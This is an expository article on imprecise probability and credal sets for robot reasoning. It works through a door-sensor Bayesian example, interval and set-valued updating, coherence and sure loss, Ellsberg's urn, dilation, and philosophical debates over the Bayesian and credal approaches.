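# Imprecise Probability and Imprecise-Information Processing for Intelligent Robots and Anthropomorphic Systems

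## Precise Bayesian updating and three kinds of imprecision

Imprecise probability describes uncertainty with bounds on probabilities, or sets of them, where ordinary probability theory gives each event one exact number. Imprecise-information processing, which Shiyou Lian of Xi'an Shiyou University in China proposed as a field of its own, instead deals with words such as "near" and "tall", whose meanings have no sharp boundaries. Both matter to robotics because Bayesian updating, the standard way for robots to learn from evidence, assumes exact inputs, and a robot often lacks some of them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses probability to describe noisy sensors and uncertain robot states, and counts Bayes' rule among the foundations of the filters that estimate where a robot is.

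### A door in exact numbers

A robot has to judge whether a door is open. Before any sensor reading, its program assigns a prior probability of 0.45 to "open" and 0.55 to "closed". The sensor reports "open" 80% of the time when the door is open and 10% of the time when it is closed. These two figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of that reading given each state of the door.

Now the sensor reports "open". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each state by the likelihood of the reading in that state, then divides by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1:

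P(open, given the reading) = (0.8 × 0.45) / (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55) = 0.36 / 0.415 ≈ 0.87

The result, 0.87, is the posterior probability that the door is open, given the reading. If the reading had been "closed", the likelihoods would have been 0.2 and 0.9, and the posterior would have dropped to about 0.15.

Bayes' rule is useful because the robot needs the probability that a door is open given a sensor reading, which nobody can look up. The rule calculates it using the probability of that reading given an open door, which engineers can measure by parking the robot in front of an open door and counting how often the reading occurs. Sridharan calls this second probability "causal" knowledge in *Probability Basics*, a set of lecture slides from Edinburgh, and notes that it is often easier to obtain.

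The calculation took five inputs:

- the prior, 0.45;
- the rate of correct "open" reports, 0.8;
- the rate of false "open" reports, 0.1;
- a definite reading, "open";
- a sharp line between the two states, so that the door is either open or closed and never open to some degree.

In repeated updating, the posterior becomes the next prior. A second "open" report then raises the probability from 0.87 to 0.98, but only if the sensor's errors on the two occasions are independent. If sunlight on a glass door causes the same sensor error both times, the second report adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.87. Sridharan lists the assumptions behind the full method as a static world, independent noise and a perfect model with no approximation errors.

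An error in one input can noticeably change a Bayesian posterior, as two course examples show. The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03* works the door problem with a prior of 0.5, a correct-report rate of 0.6 and a false-report rate of 0.2, and gets a posterior of 0.75. The Edinburgh slides use the same prior and correct-report rate but a false-report rate of 0.3, which lowers the posterior to 0.67. Teachers can choose the false-report rate for a classroom example, but on a real robot somebody has to measure it, perhaps from a few dozen trials in a corridor with different lighting.

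### Bounds, sets and words

In the simplest kind of imprecision, the robot's designers know a probability only within bounds. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives the example of a robot that moves along three points, where each attempted move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The robot needs two successes to get from the first point to the third, so the probability that it arrives after two attempts is between 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The description gives no reason to prefer the middle of that range to its ends as a guess.

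A robot can also have exact probabilities but a coarse observation. Suppose a sonar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 5 cm and publishes nothing else about the error. A reading of 2.00 m then places the wall between 1.95 m and 2.05 m, with no indication of where. Similarly, if a pillar partly blocks a camera's view of a door, the image may rule out "closed" but be consistent with both "open" and "ajar", so the observation is the set {open, ajar}. Bayes' rule still needs the likelihood of that observation in each state, including how often the camera would produce it when the door is open and how often when it is ajar, but the set does not contain this information.

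Another kind of imprecision comes from words. Someone tells the robot that the cup is near the door. A cup 30 cm away is near and a cup 6 m away is not, but no one can name the centimetre at which "near" stops. Even if the robot measured the distance to the millimetre, "is the cup near the door?" might still have no plain yes or no answer. The last input on the list, a sharp line between states, is missing. A common remedy is a membership function, which gives the degree to which each distance fits the word. It might give 1.5 m a degree of 0.6. That figure measures how well "near" fits a known distance, so it is not a 60% probability.

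A single message can contain all three kinds of imprecision. In "The cup is probably near one of the two doors", "probably" gives a loose probability, "one of the two doors" gives a set of two places, and "near" is a graded word.

### Two meanings of "imprecise"

The research literature on bounded probabilities took its name largely from Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the use of "imprecise" as an umbrella term goes back at least to that book. The philosopher Isaac Levi had used the word more narrowly. He called a belief "imprecise" when a person had a definite degree of belief but could not introspect or report it exactly, and "indeterminate" when there was no definite degree to report. He thought the second case was the interesting one. Walley's broader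 sense, which covers both cases, became the standard one.

In *Principles of Imprecise-Information Processing*, Lian (2016) uses "imprecise information" in a different sense, to mean mainly information in words without strict standards of application, such as "tall", "nearby", "fast" and "morning". Lian calls the ideas behind such words flexible concepts, where most authors would call them fuzzy or vague. The definition expressly excludes imprecision that comes from coarse units or broad place names, as when someone gives the country where a person lives but not the city. It therefore leaves out many of a robot's set-valued observations, which establish only that the truth lies in some set.

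Lian also insists that imprecision and uncertainty are independent attributes of information. "It might rain tomorrow" is uncertain because nobody knows yet whether it is true. "He is tall" is imprecise even if everyone knows the man's height. On this account, work on uncertainty deals with whether a statement is true, and work on imprecision deals with how strongly it is true. A statement can also be both uncertain and imprecise, as in "the door might be wide."

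For a listener, imprecision and uncertainty are harder to separate. A robot that hears "the cup is near the door" has to send its arm to a particular place, but "near" leaves that place uncertain. The graded word becomes ordinary uncertainty about a position, so a designer who separates the two subjects in theory has to combine them in the program. Lian accepts that they are linked and devotes part of the book to the links. The bookseller Ark's page for *Principles of Imprecise Information Processing* describes a second edition that still treats imprecision as distinct from uncertainty and now proposes to combine the theory with large language models.

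Roboticists also use "imprecise" in a third, everyday sense, to mean noisy. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes a robot driving towards a wall with an "imprecise" sonar, which measures the right distance with probability 0.8 and is off by one unit in either direction with probability 0.1 each. Because these probabilities are exact, Bayes' rule handles the noise with no extra theory.

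The phrase "anthropomorphic intelligent systems" is also Lian's. It refers to computer systems that handle information the way people do, and *A New Theoretical and Technological System of Imprecise-Information Processing* (Lian, 2016) gives intelligent robots as the example. Lian proposes that developers could use the theory to build systems for tasks including recognition, decision-making, control, diagnosis, forecasting and translation, but the paper does not describe a robot that uses it.

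### The Bayesian reply

A committed Bayesian can handle bounded probabilities within standard theory. If a false-report rate is unknown, the Bayesian puts a probability distribution over its possible values and averages over them, as for any other unknown quantity. A distribution over a probability is usually called a second-order distribution, and models built in such layers are called hierarchical.

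Suppose the engineers know only that the door sensor's false-report rate lies between 0 and 0.2, and they spread their belief evenly over that range. The average rate is 0.1, so one "open" report gives a posterior of 0.87, the same as when the rate was known. The posteriors differ after a second "open" report. With a known rate of 0.1, two false reports in a row from a closed door have probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With the unknown rate, the probability is the average of the squared rate, 0.0133, which is higher because the bad sensors in the range produce most of the double errors. The posterior after two reports is therefore 0.975 instead of 0.981. This small reduction is appropriate because repeated reports from a sensor of unknown quality should count for a little less.

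So averaging keeps the information that governs learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coins, one that has landed heads on about half of a hundred tosses and one that nobody has tossed. Both get a probability of 0.5 for heads. But if each starts from an even spread over all possible biases, heads on the next toss raises the probability for the untested coin from 0.5 to 0.67, and for the tested coin (with exactly 50 heads so far) only to about 0.505. Philosophers call this resistance to new evidence resiliency. Lassiter (2020), in *Representing credal imprecision*, builds a general defence on this kind of structure, arguing that hierarchical models represent grades of imprecision automatically and learn from a state of ignorance in which sets of probabilities, updated in the standard way, can get stuck.

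The averaged probability does not show how it came about. A route planner given only the figure 0.5 for each of two corridors being clear cannot tell which figure rests on a hundred trips and which on none. Passing on the whole second-order distribution supplies that information but does not change the choice for a single trip, because maximising expected value depends only on the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the resiliency reply therefore cannot justify a preference for betting on the tested coin. It adds that a rule giving extra weight to resilient probabilities would depart from orthodoxy as much as imprecise probability does. This need not trouble a Bayesian, since indifference may be correct for one trip with equal stakes. Over many trips, the second-order distribution can give the robot a reason to try the untried corridor, because it may learn something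 useful there.

The hidden spread can be measured. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes the usual method, which splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and a fair coin has 1 bit. The aleatoric part comes from chance in the outcome itself, and the epistemic part comes from not knowing the right probability. For a coin known to be fair, the whole bit is aleatoric. For a coin whose bias could be anything, with every value equally likely, the split is 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 bits epistemic. The epistemic figure looks low for a state meant to express complete ignorance of the bias, since a coin known to have either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, has a full bit of epistemic uncertainty. The paper also reports criticism that the split lacks several properties that such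 a measure should have.

A more basic difficulty is justifying the choice of second-order distribution. If we know only that a robot's speed lies between 0.5 and 2 metres per second, an even spread over speeds gives a probability of 2/3 that it is moving faster than 1 metre per second. We could equally describe what we know in terms of the time the robot takes to cover a metre, which lies between 0.5 and 2 seconds. An even spread over times gives the same event a probability of 1/3. What counts as "even" depends on the choice of scale, and adding a layer to the model only moves that choice up a level. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) raises this objection to hierarchical models. It also argues that the single distribution they produce cannot measure epistemic uncertainty. That is a fair criticism of the averaged prediction, but not of the second-order distribution behind it, whose spread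 does carry that information.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) argues that a second-order distribution makes sense when the truth to be learned is itself a distribution, and that an ordinary distribution is enough when the truth is a fixed quantity. A sensor's false-report rate meets the first condition, since there is a real frequency to be wrong about. Whether the prior of 0.45 does too depends on what it means. If it stands for the share of mornings on which this door is open, the engineers can be unsure of that share and spread their belief over its possible values. If it is only a degree of belief about one door on one morning, a second-order distribution has no further fact to describe, and the worry that 0.45 is too exact remains.

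*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) observes that committing to one estimated distribution means treating it as the truth, and concludes that some second-order description is necessary. Bayesians agree, and put weights on the candidate distributions. The paper instead uses a credal set, which contains the candidate distributions without weights.

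## Sets of probabilities as a model of belief

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Suppose the engineers know only that the door in the earlier example is open on between 40% and 70% of mornings. Their credal set contains every distribution that gives "open" a probability between 0.4 and 0.7 and gives "closed" the rest. The set doesn't weight these distributions, so a probability of 0.55 for "open" counts as no more credible than 0.41.

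The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For "open" these are 0.4 and 0.7, and for "closed" they are 0.3 and 0.6. The member that gives "open" its largest value also gives "closed" its smallest. The same holds for any event A:

upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A

A program therefore needs to store only the lower values. A precise probability is the special case of a set with one member. At the other extreme, the vacuous set contains every distribution and assigns the interval [0, 1] to any event that is neither certain nor impossible.

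Most authors take credal sets to be closed and convex. In a closed set, some member attains each lower probability. In a convex set, any weighted average of two members is also a member. A set defined by a finite list of conditions, such as "at least 0.4", has a finite number of corners, called extreme points, and the lowest expected value of any payoff occurs at one of them. A set over two states has at most two corners, but a set over three states can have any number. Antonucci (2012), in *Imprecise Probability Theory*, warns that the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

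### Buying and selling prices

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained probabilities as prices. On his account, if a ticket pays €100 when A happens and nothing otherwise, your probability for A is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, divided by €100.

Peter Walley dropped the assumption that the two prices must coincide. On his reading, the lower probability is the highest price you would buy at, and the upper probability is the lowest price you would sell at. Someone with the interval [0.4, 0.7] for "open" would pay up to €40 for the ticket, would sell it for €70 or more, and would not trade at prices in between. Seamus Bradley's 2019 chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* points out that real bookmakers and traders also quote two prices. Part of the gap is their profit, but there is evidence that the gap also depends on how uncertain they are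 about what they are selling.

Robots make similar bets when they spend time or other resources on uncertain gains. Suppose an open door would save a robot 100 seconds. Every probability in the set justifies spending up to 40 seconds to try the door, and none justifies spending more than 70. Between those limits, the set does not determine whether the robot should try it. These limits make sense only if each extra second or euro is worth the same as the last. *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (Miranda, 2025) lists this assumption as a weakness of the betting approach.

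### Sure loss and coherence

Some lists of bounds contradict themselves. Suppose a program has a lower probability of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A. If these are read as buying prices for tickets that pay €100, the program is committed to paying €60 for a ticket on A and €50 for a ticket on not-A. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so the program spends €110 to receive €100 whatever happens, which is called a sure loss. No distribution satisfies both bounds, because the two probabilities would add up to at least 1.1, so the credal set is empty. As Miranda explains, bounds avoid sure loss exactly when at least one distribution satisfies all of them.

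Bounds can pass that test and still be looser than they should be. Suppose a robot is looking for a cup that must be in one of three rooms, and its program contains these intervals:

- kitchen: [0.5, 0.9]
- hall: [0.2, 0.3]
- office: [0.2, 0.3]

Some distributions fit the intervals, such as 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.2 each for the hall and the office. But none gives the kitchen 0.9, because the hall and the office must each have at least 0.2. The kitchen can have at most 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so its interval should be [0.5, 0.6]. The other bounds can stay as they are.

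The prices lead to the same correction. Buying the hall and office tickets for €20 each costs €40 and returns €100 if the cup is not in the kitchen. Selling a kitchen ticket for €60 has the same result in every case. A program willing to buy at those prices should therefore also be willing to sell a kitchen ticket for €60, so a minimum selling price of €90 is too high.

Bounds are coherent when each one is attained by some member of the credal set. The smallest correction that makes them coherent is called the natural extension, and a robot's program can calculate it without new evidence. Antonucci treats incoherence as a less serious fault than sure loss. Calculation cannot repair sure loss, because the credal set is then empty and at least one of the robot's inputs is wrong.

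### The Ellsberg urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, described choices that no single probability distribution can explain. In the usual version, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one marble, and each bet below pays the same prize if it wins.

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
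| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. If they maximised expected value with one distribution, preferring I to II would mean that red is more probable than blue. Preferring IV to III would mean that blue or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and so that blue is more probable than red. No distribution satisfies both. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, nevertheless called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and attributed it to many reasonable people.

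A credal set can accommodate these choices. Each distribution in the set assigns probability 1/3 to red, some value b between 0 and 2/3 to blue, and 2/3 − b to yellow. Someone who ranks bets by their lowest probability of winning will prefer I to II (1/3 against 0) and IV to III (2/3 against 1/3). Other decision rules are possible, so the choices do not follow from the set alone.

Researchers disagree about how much the urn bets reveal about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pattern as robust among many experimental subjects, but also cites studies that suggest it is rarer than most people think. One of these, *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, used a smaller urn and looked for the point at which people became indifferent between the risky bet and the ambiguous one. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead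 that people choose as they do because they suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged it. A suspicious player with precise probabilities could make the same choices.

The urn also shows that intervals can lose the relationship between probabilities. Blue and yellow each have the interval [0, 2/3], but their probabilities add up to 2/3 in every member of the set, so holding a ticket on each colour gives a 2/3 chance of a prize. A program that uses only the two intervals adds their lowest values and gets 0 for the pair. It can recover the relationship if it also keeps the 1/3 for red and the rule that the three probabilities add up to 1.

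### What each kind of model can express

In other cases the lost information is gone for good, and how much survives depends on what the model records.

| Model | What it records |
|---|---|
| Probability intervals | A lower and an upper probability for each single outcome |
| P-box | Bounds on the probability that a quantity is at most x, for every x |
| Lower probability | A lower bound for every event, including combinations of outcomes |
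| Lower prevision | The lowest expected value of every payoff that depends on the outcome |
| Credal set | The distributions themselves |

*Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives an example of two coin tosses that probability intervals for the joint outcomes cannot fully describe. Heads has probability 1/2 on each toss, but the tosses may depend on each other in any way. For instance, the person tossing the coin may place it the second time to match the first result. Because the dependence is unknown, each of the four joint outcomes has a probability between 0 and 1/2. Those four intervals also allow "heads then heads" and "heads then tails" to have probability 1/2 each, which would make the first toss certain to land heads. Lower probabilities for all events rule this out, because they include the exact probability of 1/2 for heads on the first toss.

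Lower probabilities, in turn, cannot always represent comparative judgments. In another of Walley's examples, a football fan judges that a win is no more probable than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The resulting credal set has three corners. At one, a win and a draw each have probability 1/2 and a loss has probability 0. At another, a win has probability 1/2 and the other two results have 1/4 each. At the last, all three results are equally probable. The bounds are therefore [1/3, 1/2] for a win, [1/4, 1/2] for a draw and [0, 1/3] for a loss. But these bounds also admit a distribution that gives a win 1/3, a draw 1/2 and a loss 1/6, which makes a draw more probable than a win, contrary to the fan's judgment.

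The difference affects both bets and learning. For a bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw, the lowest expected value is 0 under the fan's judgements and −1/6 under the bounds alone. If the fan then learns that the team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 under the judgements and 2/5 under the bounds.

Lower previsions keep the comparison, because "a win is at least as probable as a draw" becomes the statement that the bet just described has a lowest expected value of at least 0. "Prevision" is de Finetti's word for an expected value understood as a fair price. Each coherent lower prevision defined on all payoffs corresponds to exactly one closed convex credal set, so a programmer can use whichever is more convenient. Walley argues that models built directly on preferences between gambles are more general, partly because lower previsions do not determine what to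 believe after an event whose lower probability was 0.

P-boxes suit quantities such as distances. For example, a robot's p-box might give a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 that the nearest obstacle is within 1 metre, and 0.5 to 0.7 that it is within 2 metres. If the engineers also know that the probability of the nearest obstacle being between 1 and 2 metres away is exactly 0.3, the p-box cannot represent this, because its bounds allow any value from 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

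P-boxes are good at carrying ignorance through a calculation. Suppose all we know about two factors is that each lies between 0 and 1. If an engineer gives each a uniform distribution and treats them as independent, the probability that their product exceeds 0.9 is about 0.5%. That small figure comes entirely from the assumed distributions. Bradley warns against this practice in computer simulation, where it can make extreme results look improbable without any evidence that they are.

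### Reasons for using sets

The usual argument for sets of probabilities is that they separate the balance of the evidence from its amount. The coin tossed a hundred times can have a narrow interval around 0.5, and the untested coin can have [0, 1]. However, a wide interval does not always mean that there is little evidence. If one reliable witness reports that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one reports that it favours tails, the interval is wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

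Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, describes an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue, so the probability of drawing a blue ball lies in the interval [0, 0.7]. A friend tells you that between 30 and 60 of the balls are blue, which narrows the interval to [0.3, 0.6]. Then a more trustworthy friend convinces you that the first was lying, and the interval widens again to about [0, 0.7]. You now have more evidence than at the start but about the same interval. Lyon takes width to measure how specific the evidence is, which seems right. Some observations widen an interval whatever their outcome, which is called dilation.

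Sets can also represent the lack of a preference, which differs from indifference. If two bets seem equally good to you, an extra €1 for taking one of them should settle the choice. In Ellsberg's urn with a €100 prize, the red bet has an expected value of €33.33 and the blue bet has one between €0 and €66.67. An extra €1 for taking the blue bet raises its range to between €1 and €67.67, which still extends above and below €33.33, so the choice remains unsettled. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that the evidence in such cases does not justify insisting on a complete set of preferences. The robot must still act eventually, but its program could treat the missing preference as a reason to look again or ask a person.

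A set of probabilities can also represent total ignorance consistently. An even spread over a robot's speed conflicted with an even spread over the time it takes per metre. The set of all distributions avoids this conflict because it gives "faster than 1 metre per second" the interval [0, 1] on either scale. However, that interval gives a planner no information about whether the robot exceeds that speed.

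The argument from expert disagreement is less conclusive. Suppose one engineer thinks each of two sensors has a 1/3 chance of failing today, and another thinks each has a 2/3 chance. Both believe the failures are independent. Averaging their distributions gives each sensor a 1/2 chance of failing, so if the failures were still independent, the probability that both fail would be 1/4. But the averaged probability that both fail is (1/9 + 4/9)/2 = 5/18, or about 0.28. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these numbers to show that averaging can fail to preserve a judgment that all the experts share.

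A set containing only the two opinions preserves the agreement, but a convex set does not, because it also contains their average. A Bayesian can also defend the 5/18. If we do not know which engineer is right, the failure of one sensor is evidence that the pessimist is right, so it should raise the probability that the other fails too.

### Unknown probabilities and indeterminate beliefs

The same interval can describe two different situations. In what Miranda calls the epistemic interpretation, one exact probability governs the experiment, and the credal set contains the candidates for it. For example, a sensor may have one exact false-report rate, which more testing should roughly reveal. In the other situation, the belief itself is indeterminate, in Levi's sense, and no member of the set is correct.

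Ellsberg's urn can involve both. The number of blue marbles is definite, but the player has not been told it, and the player's belief about the draw may still be indeterminate. The philosopher Katie Steele pointed out that a set of distributions makes Ellsberg's choices rational only if the belief is indeterminate. If the player had an exact but hidden degree of belief, one distribution in the set would describe it, and a rational player would maximise expected value under that distribution. Maximising expected value under any single distribution does not produce Ellsberg's choices.

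Engineers have to ask a similar question about the world, namely whether one fixed probability applies every time. Suppose the door has a probability between 0.4 and 0.7 of being open each morning, independently of other mornings. If that probability is fixed but unknown, the chance that the door is open on exactly one of the next two mornings is between 0.42 and 0.50. If it can change between mornings within the same bounds, the chance can reach 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54. Engineers cannot tell from the interval [0.4, 0.7] alone which calculation to use.

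Convexity raises the same issue. If a sensor came from one of two factories, with false-report rates of 0.1 and 0.3, a convex set of possible rates includes 0.2 even though neither factory has that rate. The added values don't change the highest and lowest prices of a bet on the next false report, since those occur at 0.1 and 0.3, but they misrepresent what the engineers know.

### Where the endpoints come from

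People often use intervals because they cannot justify an exact number. But someone who cannot explain why their probability of rain is 0.80 and not 0.79 probably cannot explain why their interval is [0.7, 0.9] and not [0.69, 0.91]. Lyon notes that credal sets have precise boundaries, while beliefs, like clouds, do not. Moving to sets of sets only repeats the problem one level up. Jon Williamson, a philosopher who defends precise probabilities, concludes that we should stop at a single distribution.

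The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that where to stop is a practical choice, and that a model should be only as complicated as its use requires. Lyon similarly treats credal sets as imperfect models of vague beliefs, and proposes using an interval together with a single best estimate. These replies justify having some endpoints, but do not determine which ones to use.

Endpoints come from several sources, some much better founded than others. In Ellsberg's urn, they follow from stated facts. They can also follow from exact probabilities when nobody knows how two events are related. If a robot's camera finds the cup with probability 0.8 and its gripper works with probability 0.7, the probability that both succeed is at least 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 and at most 0.7. These endpoints are as trustworthy as the two original numbers. Assuming independence would give 0.56, but that assumption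 needs its own evidence.

Endpoints that translate words are more arbitrary. Antonucci reproduces a table by Walley in which "quite probable" means at least 0.6 and "has a good chance" means between 0.4 and 0.85. Such a table makes a program consistent, but the meaning of "quite probable" doesn't set the lower limit at 0.6.

Another method, the contamination model, starts from a best guess and a fixed share of error, which the modeller has to justify. Every member of the set mixes the best guess with an arbitrary distribution. With a best guess of 0.45 for "open" and an error share of 10%, the interval runs from 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 to 0.405 + 0.1 = 0.505.

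In machine learning, the endpoints of a probability interval often come from several trained predictors. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) describes this as a typical construction, in which the lower probability is the smallest value any predictor gives. The interval then depends on how many predictors there are and how they differ. If they all learned from the same unrepresentative data, they may agree closely on a wrong answer and produce a narrow interval.

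A sensible check is to move the endpoints a little and see whether the robot's action changes. If trying the door takes 20 seconds and an open door saves 100, the action is the same whether the lower probability is 0.40 or 0.37. If trying the door takes 39 seconds, the action depends on which value is used, so it is worth estimating the lower probability more carefully.

Endpoints are harder to grade against outcomes. Forecasters grade precise probabilities with scoring rules, which turn a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters expect their best score only if they report the probabilities they actually hold. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that gives a single real number can be strictly proper for imprecise probabilities. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler have since proposed a weaker requirement that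 a single-number rule can meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the failure serious, and it is a practical problem for engineers, who have no equally well-founded score for choosing between a narrow interval that is sometimes wrong and a wide one that is rarely useful.

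## Updating a set of probabilities

The generalised Bayes rule updates a credal set on new evidence by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and keeping all the results. An event's new bounds are its smallest and largest posterior probabilities. Statisticians use the same method to check how much a conclusion depends on the choice of prior. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes the version by Larry Wasserman, who called the set of priors an envelope.

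### The door with bounds

Suppose the engineers know only that the door is open on between 30% and 60% of mornings. The sensor has the exact rates used earlier, 0.8 for correct "open" reports and 0.1 for false ones, and it now reports "open". The lowest prior gives

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

and the highest gives 0.48 / 0.52 ≈ 0.92. A higher prior always gives a higher posterior, so the other priors fall in between. The interval has moved from [0.30, 0.60] to [0.77, 0.92] and is half as wide.

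The new lower probability is still a buying price, now for a ticket that is refunded if the sensor reports "closed" and otherwise pays €100 if the door is open. Under the lowest prior, the buyer receives the €100 with probability 0.24 and gets no refund with probability 0.31, so the ticket breaks even at €24 / 0.31, or about €77.

Now suppose the engineers have tested the sensor only briefly, and can say only that its correct-report rate lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and its false-report rate between 0.05 and 0.2. Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, prove a formula for this case. The posterior rises with the prior and with the correct-report rate, and falls as the false-report rate rises. The lower end therefore combines the lowest prior, the lowest correct-report rate and the highest false-report rate, and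 the upper end combines the opposite extremes:

- lower: 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.60
- upper: 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.96

The table compares these results with exact updating from a prior of 0.45.

| Reading | Exact prior and rates | Prior in bounds, exact rates | Prior and rates in bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.45 | [0.30, 0.60] | [0.30, 0.60] |
| "open" | 0.87 | [0.77, 0.92] | [0.60, 0.96] |
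| "closed" | 0.15 | [0.09, 0.25] | [0.04, 0.36] |
| "open", then "closed" | 0.59 | [0.43, 0.73] | [0.14, 0.91] |

In the last column, either reading widens the robot's interval, but the readings are still useful. If an open door saves 100 seconds, the robot could justify spending 30 seconds trying the door before an "open" report and 60 seconds afterwards. A second "open" report would raise the interval to [0.84, 0.998]. After two conflicting reports, however, the robot knows less about the door than it did at the start.

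The interval [0.14, 0.91] assumes that each reading has its own unknown rates, as when two different sensors take them. Its lower end uses a correct-report rate of 0.7 for the first reading and 0.9 for the second. If one sensor with fixed rates took both readings, the correct-report rate would have to be the same for both, and the interval would be [0.19, 0.87]. A program that stores only the interval after each reading cannot calculate this narrower interval, because it has no record that the two readings share the same rates.

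Rates can also depend on each other. Lowering a detector's threshold usually raises both its correct and its false reports. Edalat and colleagues work through an example with rates linked in this way and obtain the interval [0.29, 0.95]. Treating the same ranges as unrelated would widen it to [0.24, 0.95].

The same paper applies the formula to a medical test. Between 1% and 5% of patients have the disease, the test detects it in 85% to 95% of those who do, and it gives a false positive in 1% to 10% of those who do not. At the midpoint of every range, a positive result means a 33.6% probability of disease. Using the full ranges, the probability runs from 7.9% to 83.3%. Most of that spread comes from the false-positive rate. With the other two inputs at their midpoints, varying it moves the probability between about 22% and 74%, while varying only the detection rate moves it between 32% and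 35%. An engineer with a similar sensor and limited time for testing should therefore use that time to measure the false-positive rate more precisely.

Edalat and colleagues work in domain theory, a branch of mathematics that computer scientists use to describe calculation with partial information. This lets them condition on events that cannot be described completely. In one example, a quantity lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A sensor always reports "high" above 0.6 and never between 0.1 and 0.6, but a fault may make it report "high" below 0.1. The critical range certainly includes 0.8 to 0.85, certainly excludes everything below 0.7 or above 0.95, and may or may not include the rest. Given a "high" reading, their formula gives a probability between 0.1 and 0.7 that the quantity is critical. The true probability lies within these bounds, but the upper bound is higher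 than necessary, because the highest probability consistent with both descriptions is 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625.

### Dilation

The uncertain sensor widened the robot's interval and moved it. In dilation, the interval widens and still contains the old one, whichever outcome the robot observes. The philosopher Roger White described the best-known example in 2010.

Suppose you know nothing about a claim X, but a friend knows whether it is true. The friend takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and writes the other on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

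1. Pick one distribution from your credal set, and let x be the probability it gives to X. It gives heads a probability of 1/2, since the coin is fair and the toss does not depend on X.
2. "X" faces up if X is true and the coin lands heads, which has probability x/2, or if X is false and the coin lands tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2. The total is 1/2.
3. The posterior for heads is therefore (x/2) / (1/2) = x.
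4. You know nothing about X, so x takes every value from 0 to 1, and the interval for heads becomes [0, 1].

If "not X" had been face up, the posterior would have been 1 − x, and the interval would again have been [0, 1]. So the probability goes from exactly 1/2 to vacuous whichever side shows.

A wiring fault could put a robot in the same position. Suppose a door is open on exactly half of mornings and its sensor never errs, but the sensor may be wired backwards. With no information about how likely that is, either reading widens the probability that the door is open from 1/2 to [0, 1]. If the probability of correct wiring lies between 0.4 and 0.7, a reading of "open" gives [0.4, 0.7] and "closed" gives [0.3, 0.6]. A Bayesian who assigns 1/2 to each wiring stays at 1/2 after any reading, which amounts to ignoring the sensor. Under either model, a single look at the door reveals how the sensor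 is wired, so later readings can be interpreted correctly.

### The objection from reflection

White argued that dilation conflicts with the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Roughly, if you know that you will rationally hold a certain probability tomorrow, you should hold it today. Before the toss, you know that your interval for heads will be [0, 1] however the coin lands, so by reflection it should already be [0, 1], even though you know that the coin is fair.

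James Joyce, a defender of credal sets, replies that the two possible belief states after the toss are different even though their intervals match. The distributions that gave X a high probability now give heads a high probability if "X" lands up and a low one if "not X" does. Each distribution obeys reflection, because its two possible posteriors, x and 1 − x, are equally likely and average 1/2. The two outcomes would leave you with different beliefs about heads, so the principle does not apply to your overall state.

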